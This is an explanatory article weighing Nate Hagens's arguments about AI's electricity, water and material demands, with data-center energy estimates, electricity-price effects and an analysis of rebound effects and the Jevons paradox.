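# Nate Hagens on AI's energy use, material footprint and rebound effects

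## Who Nate Hagens is and how his argument runs

Nate Hagens is an American educator and podcast host who speaks and writes about energy, ecology and the economy. Since 2023 he has argued that artificial intelligence is a physical industry that needs the same electricity, water and metals as everyone else, and that its spread will increase the world's use of all three.

Hagens worked in finance, at Lehman Brothers and Salomon Brothers, before turning in 2003 to the links between energy, the environment and money, according to the biography in his newsletter, The Great Simplification. In the 2000s he wrote for The Oil Drum, a website about oil depletion, and became one of its editors. He has a master's degree in finance from the University of Chicago and a doctorate in natural resources from the University of Vermont, according to the profile in Resilience's *A Country of Geniuses* (2026).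 He teaches an honors course, Reality 101, at the University of Minnesota and directs the Institute for the Study of Energy and Our Future, a small non-profit. He also hosts the podcast The Great Simplification, named after the future he expects, in which societies get by on less energy and fewer materials. Most of what he has said about AI comes from *Frankly*, his series of short solo talks on the same channel.

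Hagens said in January 2026, "I am not an AI expert, not remotely." Much of his understanding of AI comes from guests and reading. For example, he credited Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two writers on the dangers of AI, with the idea that developers grow AI models rather than build them, which he said was new to him. His lack of expertise matters less than it might because the claims he makes in his own name are mostly about energy, materials and incentives.

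### The superorganism, the carbon pulse and the wide-boundary view

Hagens uses three terms of his own in nearly every talk. The superorganism is his name for the world economy seen as one system that seeks energy and growth without anyone steering it. He summarized the idea in *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (Schmachtenberger and Hagens, 2023), a conversation about AI as a risk to the planet with Daniel Schmachtenberger, a frequent guest who speaks about threats to civilization. Hagens said that families, companies and nation states organize themselves around profits, which add up to GDP, and that GDP needs energy, materials and technology. In his view, people have handed the decisions to the market, which doesn't factor in the damage that growth does.

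In a September 2026 conversation with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks humans could never control a superintelligence, Hagens put more weight on history (Yampolskiy and Hagens, 2026). He said that civilization consists of billions of people, institutions, technologies and incentives from the past, which together behave in ways no individual intended. The claim behind the biological word is that many people each pursue an income, and their combined choices look like an appetite. It doesn't require believing that the economy has desires.

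The carbon pulse is the short period in which humans burn fossil carbon stored over millions of years. Hagens and his co-author DJ White coined the term for the Reality 101 course. To show why this period is unusual, Hagens compares the roughly 1,700 kilowatt-hours of energy in a barrel of oil to the roughly 0.6 kilowatt-hours in a day of human labor. He admits that the ratio isn't exact, because people direct their muscles more efficiently than engines use fuel. He estimates that fossil energy does the work of 500 billion human laborers, and that AI will now add "cognitive worker equivalents" to them. He has since broadened the term to include the carbon that warming releases from permafrost, methane deposits and shallow seas.

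He does not expect most people to recognize that the pulse is ending. In *The Quadruple Bifurcation*, Hagens (2025) recalled an early hunch that the details of energy and ecology would be too complex and slow for people to notice in daily life, and that they would instead feel their economic and psychological reality change.

The wide-boundary view is his phrase for judging a technology by all its effects on energy, materials, society and nature, not only by its direct use. In his March 2024 talk on AI and oil, he described how much power AI chips draw as the "micro" view. He then asked whether AI could invent new sources of energy or get more out of existing oil fields, and what people would do with the extra output if AI made the whole economy more productive. An estimate of data-center electricity covers only the narrow question. The wider ones are much harder to quantify, and most of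 Hagens's case depends on them.

### The argument in five steps

Hagens has spread the argument over many episodes. Put in order, it runs like this:

1. AI runs on physical inputs. A data center is a machine made of silicon, copper, concrete and cooling equipment, and it needs water and transmission lines.
2. AI competes with other users for those inputs. In January 2026 Hagens said it was already outbidding them, "rationing others out" by price.
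3. The efficiency that AI brings leads to more consumption. Hagens expects people to spend the savings on more shopping and more trips to Disneyland, and so on more energy.
4. AI speeds up extraction. It works as what he calls a larger straw, drawing a finite stock down faster without adding much to it.
5. AI does all this because it serves goals that are already in place, chiefly profit and power.

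The other steps of the argument depend on the last one. An aluminum smelter also needs a great deal of electricity and bids against its neighbors for it, so physical inputs and competition don't by themselves make AI a special danger. The effect of efficiency on total consumption depends on what people do with the savings. A town with a hard cap on its electricity use could leave unused every kilowatt-hour that AI saved, while a company that has to grow will find another use for it. Similarly, software that helps an oil operator drill three wells at once could help a regulator find leaking ones, and which happens more depends on who buys the software and why.

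Hagens takes this premise from Dennis Meadows, co-author of the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth* and an early guest on the podcast. As Hagens retells it, Meadows said that new tools don't change people's goals and "just amplify the priorities" of whoever holds the tool. Hagens concludes that if progress keeps meaning more production and more extraction, a better optimizer will take the world more directly "to the same cliff."

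The remark fits awkwardly with the superorganism, though, because Meadows's tool serves the priorities of whoever holds it, and no one controls the superorganism. Laws, liability and audits could change what AI does if the trouble is that particular companies and governments want the wrong things, but it is less clear who would pass the laws if nobody steers the system. Hagens leans toward both views in the January 2026 talk. He called institutions "the real alignment layer" (alignment means getting AI to do what people intend), and said that most harm in the modern world comes from bad incentives and captured institutions rather than from a lack of intelligence. He asked for treaty-level agreements. Minutes later he suggested that governments may have no choice left. They cannot repay their debts by normal means, he said, so they are betting that AI will produce enough growth to keep their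 promises credible. He labeled this last point as partly his own speculation.

Even if Meadows is right, his remark is only a reason to expect AI to raise consumption and extraction, and doesn't indicate how much. It is as consistent with an increase of half a percent as with one of fifty percent. The expectation is also conditional. In March 2024 Hagens said that "on the present course" AI's owners would use it to maximize power and profits, which implies that another course is possible.

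### What he has said since 2023, and what has changed

The conversation with Schmachtenberger came out on 17 May 2023. On 8 November, Hagens recorded the first relevant solo talk, *Artificial Intelligence vs Real Ecology* (2023), number 49 in The Great Simplification's *Frankly* series. Responding to people who hoped that AI would fix climate change, he argued that the world had just lived through an age of exponential damage to nature, and that under the same "operating system" AI could at best be a stronger tool for continuing it. Meadows already appears in the episode's notes, so the premise about goals was part of his argument almost from the start.

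In early March 2024, Hagens released *Frankly* 56, on peak oil, the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum. Nvidia, the AI chip maker, had just become worth 1.3 times as much as all the energy companies in the S&P 500 combined. Hagens thought this made no sense, because Nvidia's customers would need energy to justify the price.

He also revised two of his beliefs in that talk. He had once belonged to a peak-oil crowd that expected economic growth to end as soon as oil production peaked, a view he now called "kind of naive." He had also long expected a financial contraction to stop growth before ecological damage could. With AI, he said, growth might last long enough for damage to the oceans and climate to become the limit instead. Although he stresses scarcity, his worry here was that AI might succeed in keeping the economy growing. His biggest fear about AI at that time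 was that it would drain people's humanity, as they let machines write their letters and watched videos of puppies instead of playing with their dogs.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Lost Ark*, recorded on 27 January, Hagens (2025) discussed seven large-scale risks, from inequality to superintelligence. The episode notes from The Great Simplification add faster resource extraction and the Jevons paradox, in which better efficiency raises total energy use. Three months later, in *Artificial Intelligence* (*Frankly* 92), recorded for Earth Week, he was more open to a good outcome. He asked what it would take for the technology to be "in service of Life" and said it could either reduce humanity's impact on the planet or increase it.

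By *Frankly* 122, recorded on 29 January 2026, Hagens had lost much of that openness. Promises to use AI for good now fell "very flat" with him, though he still allowed that some amazing things might come of it. He also moved AI up on his chessboard of world problems, calling it the queen, or at least a rook or a bishop, rather than a pawn. He put it almost level with nuclear war as a systemic risk. In February he returned to the physical side. The Great Simplification's notes to *Frankly* 125, *The End of ‘Progress?’*, list AI's demand for electricity, water and materials, higher utility bills, and local opposition to data centers. The Great Simplification also lists an 8 May news episode with "Feeding the Superorganism's Brain" in its title, which echoes his January line that the superorganism was building itself a "cognitive layer" to go with its fossil-fueled muscles.

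Hagens returned to AI repeatedly in the autumn. In his conversation with Yampolskiy, recorded on 1 September, he called his position paradoxical because he likes using AI within limits but wishes nobody had invented it. He still saw AI as one piece of a larger puzzle, but increasingly as a "primary hurdle" to a benign future. In *Frankly* 161, on 9 October, he compared AI to the wings of Icarus. The summary in The Great Simplification's *Frankly* list refers to "trillions of cognitive workers" entering a civilization that already uses too much. In January he had used a figure of 50 million, borrowed from someone else's essay. The summary doesn't explain the increase, and readers should not treat either number as a measurement.

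*Frankly* 164, recorded on 26 October, is about growth in general. According to the notes from The Great Simplification, Hagens described seven ways in which growth could end, including war, social unrest, ecological decline and failures that spread from one system to the next. He argued that ingenuity cannot get around every limit, because innovation itself needs surplus energy and a working biosphere. This applies the first step of his AI argument to all technology, though the notes do not mention AI by name.

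Two weeks later, in *Frankly* 166, he raised a different objection. He doubted that AI could give good advice for a future with less energy, because everything it was trained on comes from books and habits of thought that date from the upslope of the carbon pulse. This objection would apply even if AI used almost no power.

### His reply to Dario Amodei

Hagens made his fullest statement on physical limits in *Frankly* 122, a response to an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei published the long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026. As Hagens summarizes it, Amodei compares powerful AI to a country of 50 million geniuses in a data center, says it could plausibly arrive within one to two years, and sorts the dangers into five groups: systems that act on their own in unintended ways, misuse for large-scale harm, the seizure of power,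 economic disruption, and indirect effects. Hagens admired much of the essay. He found it remarkable that an industry leader would describe catastrophic risks from his own product, and compared it to Philip Morris announcing in advance that cigarettes might cause cancer.

He complained that the essay has "almost nothing" about energy, water, materials or ecological limits, which he called a "ginormous blind spot." He said a country of geniuses would have a metabolism, like any other country. The complaint rests on his own reading of the essay. His summary of the essay is at least consistent with the complaint, since none of the five groups is about resources, although "indirect effects" is broad enough to include them. Leaving resources out is also easier to defend in an essay about how to survive a powerful technology than in a forecast of economic growth.

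But Hagens says the essay also contains a growth forecast, because Amodei's picture of a successful "adulthood" includes GDP growth of 10 to 20% a year. Hagens asks whether that is physically possible, and says it would mean doubling every five to ten years "even with efficiency gains." GDP itself would double faster, in about seven years at 10% and in under four at 20%. His range does match *energy use* if energy grows at 70% of the pace of GDP, a ratio he gave in 2024, so he probably meant energy use. If so, the objection is serious, because an economy that doubled its energy use every five to ten years would need four to sixteen times as much energy after two decades. But the objection depends on whether energy use has to keep pace with GDP in this way.

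Hagens says the omission matters because AI will compete with other uses of energy, water, land and industrial capacity, and because shortages will appear where technology people don't usually look, such as permits, grid connections, regional water supplies and silver. His example was the price of silver, which had just passed $115 an ounce. At that price, he said, silver makes up 40% of the cost of a solar panel. This doesn't establish that AI raised the price, and he gave no figure for how much of the silver went into data centers.

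The two reasons also have different consequences for Amodei. If data centers cannot get power or copper, his country of geniuses arrives late or stays small, and the dangers he lists shrink with it. If data centers can outbid everyone else, it arrives on schedule, and households, farms and other industries face the shortage. Hagens said in the same talk that AI was already outbidding other users. In that case, the missing pages on energy and water would do little to change Amodei's timetable and would mostly be about who pays for it.

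## How much electricity and water AI uses, and who else needs them

Hagens has seldom given figures for AI's consumption, and the most dramatic one he has cited is Elon Musk's. In March 2024 he told listeners that, according to Musk, AI's energy use would rise tenfold in six months and tenfold again in the next six. Hagens called this "clearly unsustainable" and expected uneven blackouts and shortages.

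Musk was actually talking about computing capacity. According to New Atlas' *Elon Musk*, he told a Bosch conference that the computing capacity being switched on for AI seemed to be growing tenfold every six months, and that this obviously couldn't go on forever. Newer chips do more computing per unit of electricity, so capacity can grow much faster than power use. Musk separately forecast that transformers, which step down the voltage from the grid, would run short first, and that in 2025 companies would be unable to find enough power for all their chips.

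Arithmetic alone rules out Hagens's version. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimated in *Energy demand from AI* (2025) that all data centers together used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2024, which was 1.5% of the world's electricity. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), Amory Lovins, a veteran advocate of energy efficiency, attributes about a quarter of data-center use to AI, or roughly 104 TWh. A hundred times that is 10,400 TWh. The world used about 27,800 TWh in 2024, based on the 2025 total and growth rate in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so AI alone would have needed more than a third of that amount within a year. If all data centers had grown a hundredfold, they would have needed about one and a half times what the whole world used.

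Hagens was right that the forecast he relayed couldn't come true. AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, while two tenfold rises would have meant 9,900% more. Musk's own electricity forecast was somewhat more accurate. There was no general shortage in 2025, but developers scrambled for grid connections and electrical equipment.

### All data centers, and AI's share of them

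Data centers also run email, banking and company databases, so they use more electricity than AI alone does. In its newest estimates, from *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the IEA puts all data centers at 485 TWh in 2025 and 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand that year. Use after 2030 is more uncertain. The agency's 2025 scenarios for 2035 range from 700 TWh, if AI adoption is weaker than expected, to more than 1,700 TWh.

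The agency expects AI-focused centers to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), puts the growth of conventional centers at 40%. Those two rates fit the totals only if AI-focused centers used about 170 TWh in 2025 and the rest about 315. This split is rough because the inputs are rounded, but it implies a 2024 figure that agrees well with Lovins. Removing the 50% growth of 2025 leaves about 113 TWh for 2024, or 27% of the data-center total.

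Two pages after his "about a fourth", however, Lovins cites an estimate that AI uses 11% of data-center power in 2025. He doesn't reconcile the two figures. One may cover only the AI processors and the other everything in the building. On the lower figure, AI uses less than 0.2% of the world's electricity, and on the split above, about 0.6%. Both shares are small, but the second is three times the first, so projections that multiply AI's current use will differ by the same factor depending on which share they start from.

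AI's share of electricity use is much larger in the United States. Data centers use roughly 4.5% of the country's electricity now and will account for more than 40% of the growth in demand over the next five years, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2026) projects from planned shipments of computing equipment that data centers will use 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which works for the power industry, gives a similar range of 9 to 17% in *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

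Analysts also disagree about how much electricity data centers use now. Canary Media, citing the Energy Institute's annual review, reported that US data centers used nearly 313 TWh in 2025. The IEA's regional figures imply about 185 TWh for 2024, and a year's growth could explain only part of the difference.

In May 2026 Hagens said that US electricity demand would rise by 10 to 12% by 2030, and that the numbers "keep getting revised upward, not down." That increase is less dramatic than it sounds, because growth of 2% a year comes to 10% in five years, and the IEA expects US demand to grow by close to 2% in 2026, according to its *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026). Hagens is right about the revisions in the United States, where EPRI's new range is 60% higher than its earlier scenarios. His claim is wrong for the world as a whole, since the IEA's projection of data center electricity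 use in 2030 rose only from 945 TWh to 950 in a year, even though spending on data centers boomed.

In the IEA's 2025 projections, data centers account for less than 10% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, a smaller share than industry, electric vehicles or air conditioning. But data centers are more geographically concentrated than electric cars. They already use more than 20% of Virginia's electricity, and *Powering Intelligence*, by Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, projects 39 to 57% by 2030. Virginians will therefore recognize the competition for power that Hagens describes much sooner than people in states with no large data centers.

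### Why small queries can add up to large totals

A single text prompt uses very little electricity. Josh You of Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) that a typical ChatGPT query took about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the figure most people were quoting. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth and colleagues at Google measured their own assistant, Gemini, and found that the median text prompt used 0.24 watt-hours, counting idle machines and cooling as well as the chips.

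If a billion people each sent ten such prompts a day, the prompts would use about 0.9 TWh a year, roughly half a percent of what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. The IEA similarly estimated that AI text queries would need less than 4 TWh a year if they replaced every conventional internet search. Training doesn't account for the rest either, at least on the estimates available in early 2025. Lovins cites an IEA figure of about 0.1% of data-center electricity for training all the large models since 2020.

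Heavier tasks are a better explanation. Making a video, reasoning at length or running an agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text reply. Kauf's chart needed a scale running to 0.4 watt-hours for simple text, and one running to 60 when she added agents. If the same billion people each gave an agent ten tasks a day, at 30 watt-hours per task, they would use about 110 TWh a year, a substantial fraction of AI's current total. Kauf argues that the planned investment makes sense only if uses like these grow enormously.

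A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little to feel guilty about, but we can infer almost nothing from that about AI's total energy use. The IEA estimates that energy per task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Data centers' total use still rose because people did more with AI and gave it more demanding tasks.

### Water on site, at the power plant and in one town

Hagens includes water among the things AI competes for, but he gave no figure for it in either his January or his May 2026 talk. How much water AI uses depends heavily on what one counts. Many data centers evaporate water on site to carry off heat, and the power plants that supply them consume more, meaning that the water evaporates or otherwise doesn't return to its source.

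In their 2024 report, the Berkeley Lab researchers estimated that US data centers consumed about 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed about 800 billion. The on-site figure is about 48 million gallons a day. US public water systems withdrew about 39 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, so data center cooling uses roughly 0.1% of that amount, and AI accounts for only part of this use.

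Elsworth and colleagues measured 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops, for the median Gemini prompt, counting only data center cooling. The Berkeley Lab totals imply that power plants use about 4.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, which would add about one milliliter to the same prompt. The total would then be about five times as large, but still tiny.

Data centers can still strain a town's limited water supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, according to city figures. Operators can switch to cooling that evaporates less water, but this generally takes more electricity, which moves some of the water use to the power plant. The figures support the version of Hagens's claim that he gave in January, when he mentioned "regional water stress."

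### Who pays for the electricity

In February 2026 Hagens said that US electricity prices had been fairly flat from 2013 to 2020 but had risen almost 40% since 2021, and he blamed data centers for part of the rise. If the 40% is not adjusted for inflation, as such figures usually aren't, general inflation accounts for well over half of it. Consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter over the same years, so the real increase in electricity prices would be about a tenth.

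The timing also counts against his argument. According to Lovins, US grid electricity use fell in 2023 and rose 2% in 2024, while data centers' share rose from 4.4% to 4.5%. An increase that small is unlikely to have driven national prices in those years. *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser et al., 2025) compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that faster growth in demand tended to lower average prices. Utilities have large fixed costs for wires and plants, so when they have spare capacity, extra sales spread those costs over more kilowatt-hours. The IEA compares this to an airline, which can lower the average fare on a route that reliably fills its planes.

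The effect reverses once spare capacity runs out. The best evidence for Hagens comes from PJM, where that happened. PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, including Virginia, and holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. The price was about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25, $270 for 2025–26 and $329 for 2026–27. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the 2025–26 bill to data centers, some of which were only forecast. Households and businesses across the region pay part of it.

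Even this is different from pricing others out, which Hagens said AI was already doing. Most households facing a higher bill keep using electricity and have less money for other things. A state regulator decides how much of the cost of new plants and wires they pay, so they aren't bidding against Google, but regulators have sometimes been generous to data centers. Lovins cites Colorado's largest utility, which offers data centers a discount of 3 cents per kilowatt-hour that other customers make up. In Virginia, a state study found that household bills could rise by $14 to $37 a month by 2040 for reasons related to AI. A regulator could write a tariff that charged data centers for all of these costs.

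Hagens expects the pressure to get worse. In May he said that the Pentagon and the large technology companies both want AI and "are likely to bid and win against everything else." Five technology companies now invest more than the whole world spends on oil and gas production, and the IEA expects the largest ones to increase their spending by another 75% in 2026. Despite this spending, the projection for 2030 has barely changed, because gas turbines, grid connections and advanced chips are all scarce, and more money can't get a new transmission line built by next year. For now, AI is pushing up other people's costs while also having to wait for the equipment and grid connections it needs.

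### Always-on loads and dispatchable capacity

Hagens also has a more technical argument, which I find the strongest part of his case on electricity.

 

Hagens said in February that AI makes "firm capacity", meaning plants that can deliver at any hour, more valuable because data centers run around the clock and their owners want guaranteed supply. He also said the dispatchable part of US supply has been shrinking for almost 20 years. A note in Resilience's *Peak Oil (Not!), Peak Dispatchability, and WEF Risks* (2026) gives his definition of dispatchable as reliable 24/7 capacity, "i.e., not wind and solar."

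The decline is real if he means electricity generated. According to the US Energy Information Administration, sources other than wind and solar generated about 4,100 TWh in 2007 and about 3,600 TWh in 2024. But a gas plant that sits idle on a windy afternoon can still run in the evening, so its lower output is weak evidence about whether the grid can meet peak demand. The capacity of plants that can run on demand grew until about 2011 and has since fallen by about a tenth, as coal plants closed faster than gas plants opened. Batteries have made up part of the loss for short peaks. A weaker version of Hagens's worry still holds, because spare capacity has shrunk just as demand has started to grow again.

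Buyers are behaving as though firm power has become more valuable. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, partly because of data centers, and technology companies have signed contracts with existing nuclear plants. Some US developers plan to generate their own power from gas on site, which the IEA says requires building 30 to 70% more capacity than the data center needs. The IEA also found that the share prices of turbine and electrical equipment makers, and of some nuclear companies, have become more closely tied to AI. Those of the energy sector as a whole have not, because AI's demand is too small to raise share prices across the sector.

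The size of the premium depends on whether data centers must run at full power all the time. Norris and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Rethinking Load Growth* that the existing US grid could take on about 76 gigawatts of new load if the new users cut back by an average of 0.25% of their maximum yearly use. The cuts would fall in the few hours when everyone else needs the most power. Owners of expensive chips won't want to idle them, but might accept it to get a grid connection years sooner. Batteries or on-site generators could also cover those hours.

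### Memory chips

The clearest case of AI pricing out other buyers involves memory chips rather than electricity. AI processors need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA reported in 2026 that a shortage had developed within six months and would probably last until at least the end of 2027. The same few manufacturers also make the ordinary memory used in phones and computers, and a production line used for AI memory can't make ordinary memory. When AI companies pay more for high-bandwidth memory, manufacturers supply less ordinary memory and its price rises.

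Some buyers will then keep an old phone or go without, which is rationing by price. Hagens had listed "industrial capacity" alongside energy, water and land in January, and so far his claim holds up best there. But memory makers can build more factories, so this shortage will last years but not permanently, unlike the limits he usually has in mind.

### The forecast of 1999

Sceptics point out that people have predicted an electricity crisis from computing before. In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills published an article in *Forbes* called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming" (reprinted in Mills and Lovins 1999, *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins*). It estimated that creating, storing and moving two megabytes of data took about a pound of coal. Lovins now recalls the article's prediction as half of US electricity by 2020, but the original passage, as given in American Scientist's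 *The Computer and the Dynamo*, has half the grid powering the digital economy "within the next decade", so by about 2009.

Huber and Mills started from an estimate that was too high. They calculated that the internet used 8% of US electricity, or 13% with stand-alone computers and chips included. Berkeley Lab researchers replaced their assumptions with measured data in *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999) and cut the internet figure by about a factor of eight, to around 1%. By 2010, data centers used about 2% of US electricity, according to a slide from NASEO, the association of state energy officials. Data centers are only part of the digital economy, but their share was still far below half the grid. Lovins says that investors who believed such claims paid for hundreds of unneeded power plants.

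The precedent is a good reason to distrust announced projects, many of which will never be built, but a weaker reason to doubt the current estimates for 2030. Berkeley Lab, which debunked the 1999 figure, now expects data centers to use more than a tenth of US electricity. It bases its estimate on equipment shipments instead of guesses about how much power each computer draws.

Lovins fears that power plants will be left without data centers to buy their output. In May, Hagens warned of the opposite problem, "stranded compute", in which data centers sit "cold and dark" because the cheap energy they were designed for has gone. Lovins wants regulators to make developers guarantee their power payments, backed by bonds or insurance, so that other customers don't pay for a wrong forecast. The guarantee would also protect those customers if Hagens turned out to be right.

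## Whether efficiency gains raise total energy use

In March 2024 Hagens predicted that AI would bring "the mother of all Jevons paradoxes." He said AI itself would need more energy, and people would spend whatever it saved them at Walmart and Home Depot and on trips to Disneyland, which would take still more energy. His example was lighting, which became more efficient as people moved from whale oil and kerosene to town gas, then to incandescent bulbs and eventually LEDs. By his account, people kept demanding more electricity for lighting.

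The Jevons paradox is named after William Stanley Jevons, an English economist who studied how long Britain's coal would last. *The Jevons Paradox In Cloud Computing* (2024) quotes his 1865 statement that it is "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically would reduce consumption. Better steam engines made coal power cheaper, so more industries bought engines and Britain burned more coal.

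Hagens expects cheaper AI to lead to more AI use and dreads it, but some people in the AI industry welcome the prospect. In early 2025 news spread that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had built a leading chatbot at a fraction of the usual cost, and American technology shares plunged. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded "Jevons paradox strikes again!", according to Planet Money's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025). He meant that companies would sell more AI as it became cheaper.

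Hagens runs three effects together, and the evidence for each is different:

- Cheaper AI leads people to use more AI. Economists call this direct rebound.
- People and companies spend the money AI saves them on other things, which take energy to make and use. This is indirect rebound.
- AI makes the whole economy grow faster, and a bigger economy uses more energy. This is part of what economists call macroeconomic rebound.

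### When a rebound becomes a paradox

The rebound effect compares what an efficiency gain actually saves with what it would have saved if nobody had changed their behavior:

Rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

If a new machine is expected to save 100 kilowatt-hours but saves only 70, the rebound is 30%. Total energy use rises only when the rebound exceeds 100%, which is called the Jevons paradox.

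Suppose energy is the whole cost of a service. Doubling the efficiency then halves the price. How much more people use depends on the price elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays constant, use of the service grows as efficiency to the power of the elasticity. Each unit of service also needs less energy, so:

Energy use is proportional to efficiency^(elasticity − 1)

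For doubled efficiency, where the expected saving is 50%, the results are:

| Price elasticity | Use of the service | Energy use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1.0 | 2 times | unchanged | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 183% |

If the energy needed per unit of a service halves and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, people use 1.41 times as much of the service. Energy use falls by 29% instead of 50%, so 41% of the expected saving is lost. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives elastic demand, which normally means an elasticity above 1, as a condition for direct rebound. Demand must be that elastic for the Jevons paradox, in which total energy use rises, but a rebound occurs at much lower elasticities.

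The rebound effect shrinks quickly when energy is a small part of the cost. If electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of a service, doubling its energy efficiency lowers the price by only 5%. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, people use only 8% more of the service, which cancels 8% of the expected energy savings. The elasticity would have to exceed 13 for total energy use to rise. AI data centers are in roughly this position, because the chips cost far more than the electricity. A better cooling system should therefore save nearly all the energy its designers expect.

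Better chips and algorithms, by contrast, cut all the costs. An algorithm that answers a question with half the computation halves the chip time, floor space and electricity. The price can then fall by half too, so the formula applies almost in full.

### Data centers before and after 2018

People who doubt the paradox often cite a study by Eric Masanet and colleagues. It found that the world's data centers used 205 TWh in 2018, only 6% more than in 2010, while their computing grew by 550%, according to Axios' *Study* (2020). Masanet's co-author Koomey wrote in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that energy per unit of computing fell by around 20% a year. Operators achieved much of this by running more work on each server, which cut the average number of servers per workload by a factor of five.

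This is weaker evidence against Jevons than it looks, because nobody observed how much computing people would have used if it had stayed expensive. Energy per unit of computing fell by about 84% over the eight years. If people would have wanted 6.5 times as much computing at any price, the rebound was zero and efficiency prevented an enormous increase in energy use. If they wanted the extra computing only because it became cheap, the rebound was 107%, a mild Jevons paradox. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between.

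Data centre electricity use has grown much faster since 2018. The IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 is about twice Masanet's figure for 2018, a rise of 12% a year, although the two used different methods. Operators that have already replaced half-idle servers with full ones can't repeat that gain. But AI itself has continued to become more efficient. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites Google's claim that it cut the energy for a median Gemini text prompt 33-fold in a year. Google has also said that adding more AI to its products may make its emissions harder to reduce.

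The IEA reported that energy per task was falling at least tenfold a year while AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity. If cheaper computing caused all of that growth, the formula gives a rough estimate of about 1.2 for the elasticity, or about 1.1 with Google's 33-fold gain. But the models also became much more capable over the same period, which would have raised demand even at the old price. The true elasticity is therefore lower, possibly below 1.

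The main academic paper on the subject, *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025), has the same difficulty. It classifies the ways AI could cause rebound. As an example of direct rebound, it cites Nvidia's shipment of 3.7 million AI processors in 2024, over a million more than the year before, even though the hardware had become more efficient. This is a useful reply to anyone who expects efficiency alone to solve the problem, because it shows that efficiency didn't stop growth, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the growth.

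### What happens when AI gets cheaper

Price data offer a more direct test. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where several companies offer the same open model at different prices. Comparing sellers of the same model on the same day, they estimated a price elasticity of demand of 1.11 (standard error 0.22). Much of that response comes from customers switching to a cheaper seller, which doesn't increase total use, so the elasticity of the whole market must be lower. They concluded that there was limited scope for a Jevons paradox in the short run. They did not rule one out in the long run, because companies take time to decide how to use cheap AI.

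Small differences in the elasticity of demand matter because the price has fallen so far. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, in a 2026 journal article with the same main title, estimate that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If energy per task fell as much as the price, an elasticity of 0.9 would halve total energy use and an elasticity of 1.1 would double it, and no existing estimate is precise enough to distinguish between those two values.

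Large discounts in the summer of 2026 provided something close to an experiment. On 27 July OpenAI began offering two of its smaller models, Luna and Terra, at half price to customers who bought through OpenRouter. Three days later it also cut Luna's list price by 80% and Terra's by 20%, bringing the total discounts to 90% and 60%. In *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6*, OpenAI described engineering work that had cut the cost of serving a model by 20%, and said the new prices made high-volume work "economical at much greater scale." According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna rose 13.8 times and use of Terra 5.6 times, while use of a sister model at full price grew by only 11%. Use of the discounted models rose enough that customers spent more in total than before.

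But about three quarters of the market share that the two models gained came from OpenAI's competitors. Other customers may have stopped buying from OpenAI directly because the half-price offer applied only on OpenRouter. In the six days after the offer ended and the price doubled, average daily use was 38% higher than during the discount, so demand was evidently growing for other reasons too. A promotion also isn't an efficiency gain, since the chips use as much electricity per word at half price as at full price.

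### Lighting, and whether demand has a ceiling

Evidence from Britain supports Hagens's lighting example over two centuries. The economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson estimated that by 2000 light cost less than a three-thousandth of what it had in 1800, and that the average person used about 6,500 times as much. Incomes had also risen about fifteenfold, so cheaper light doesn't explain all of the increase.

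The example works much less well for the most recent step. The US Department of Energy estimated that lighting used about 700 TWh of electricity in 2010 and 641 TWh in 2015, a drop of 8% while the population grew. LEDs were still a small minority of installed lamps in 2015, so compact fluorescents and other efficient lamps caused much of the drop. Still, people with efficient lamps didn't add enough light at home to cancel the saving. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) includes a model of Iranian households switching to efficient lighting, which gives a rebound of 44% even after counting effects elsewhere in the economy.

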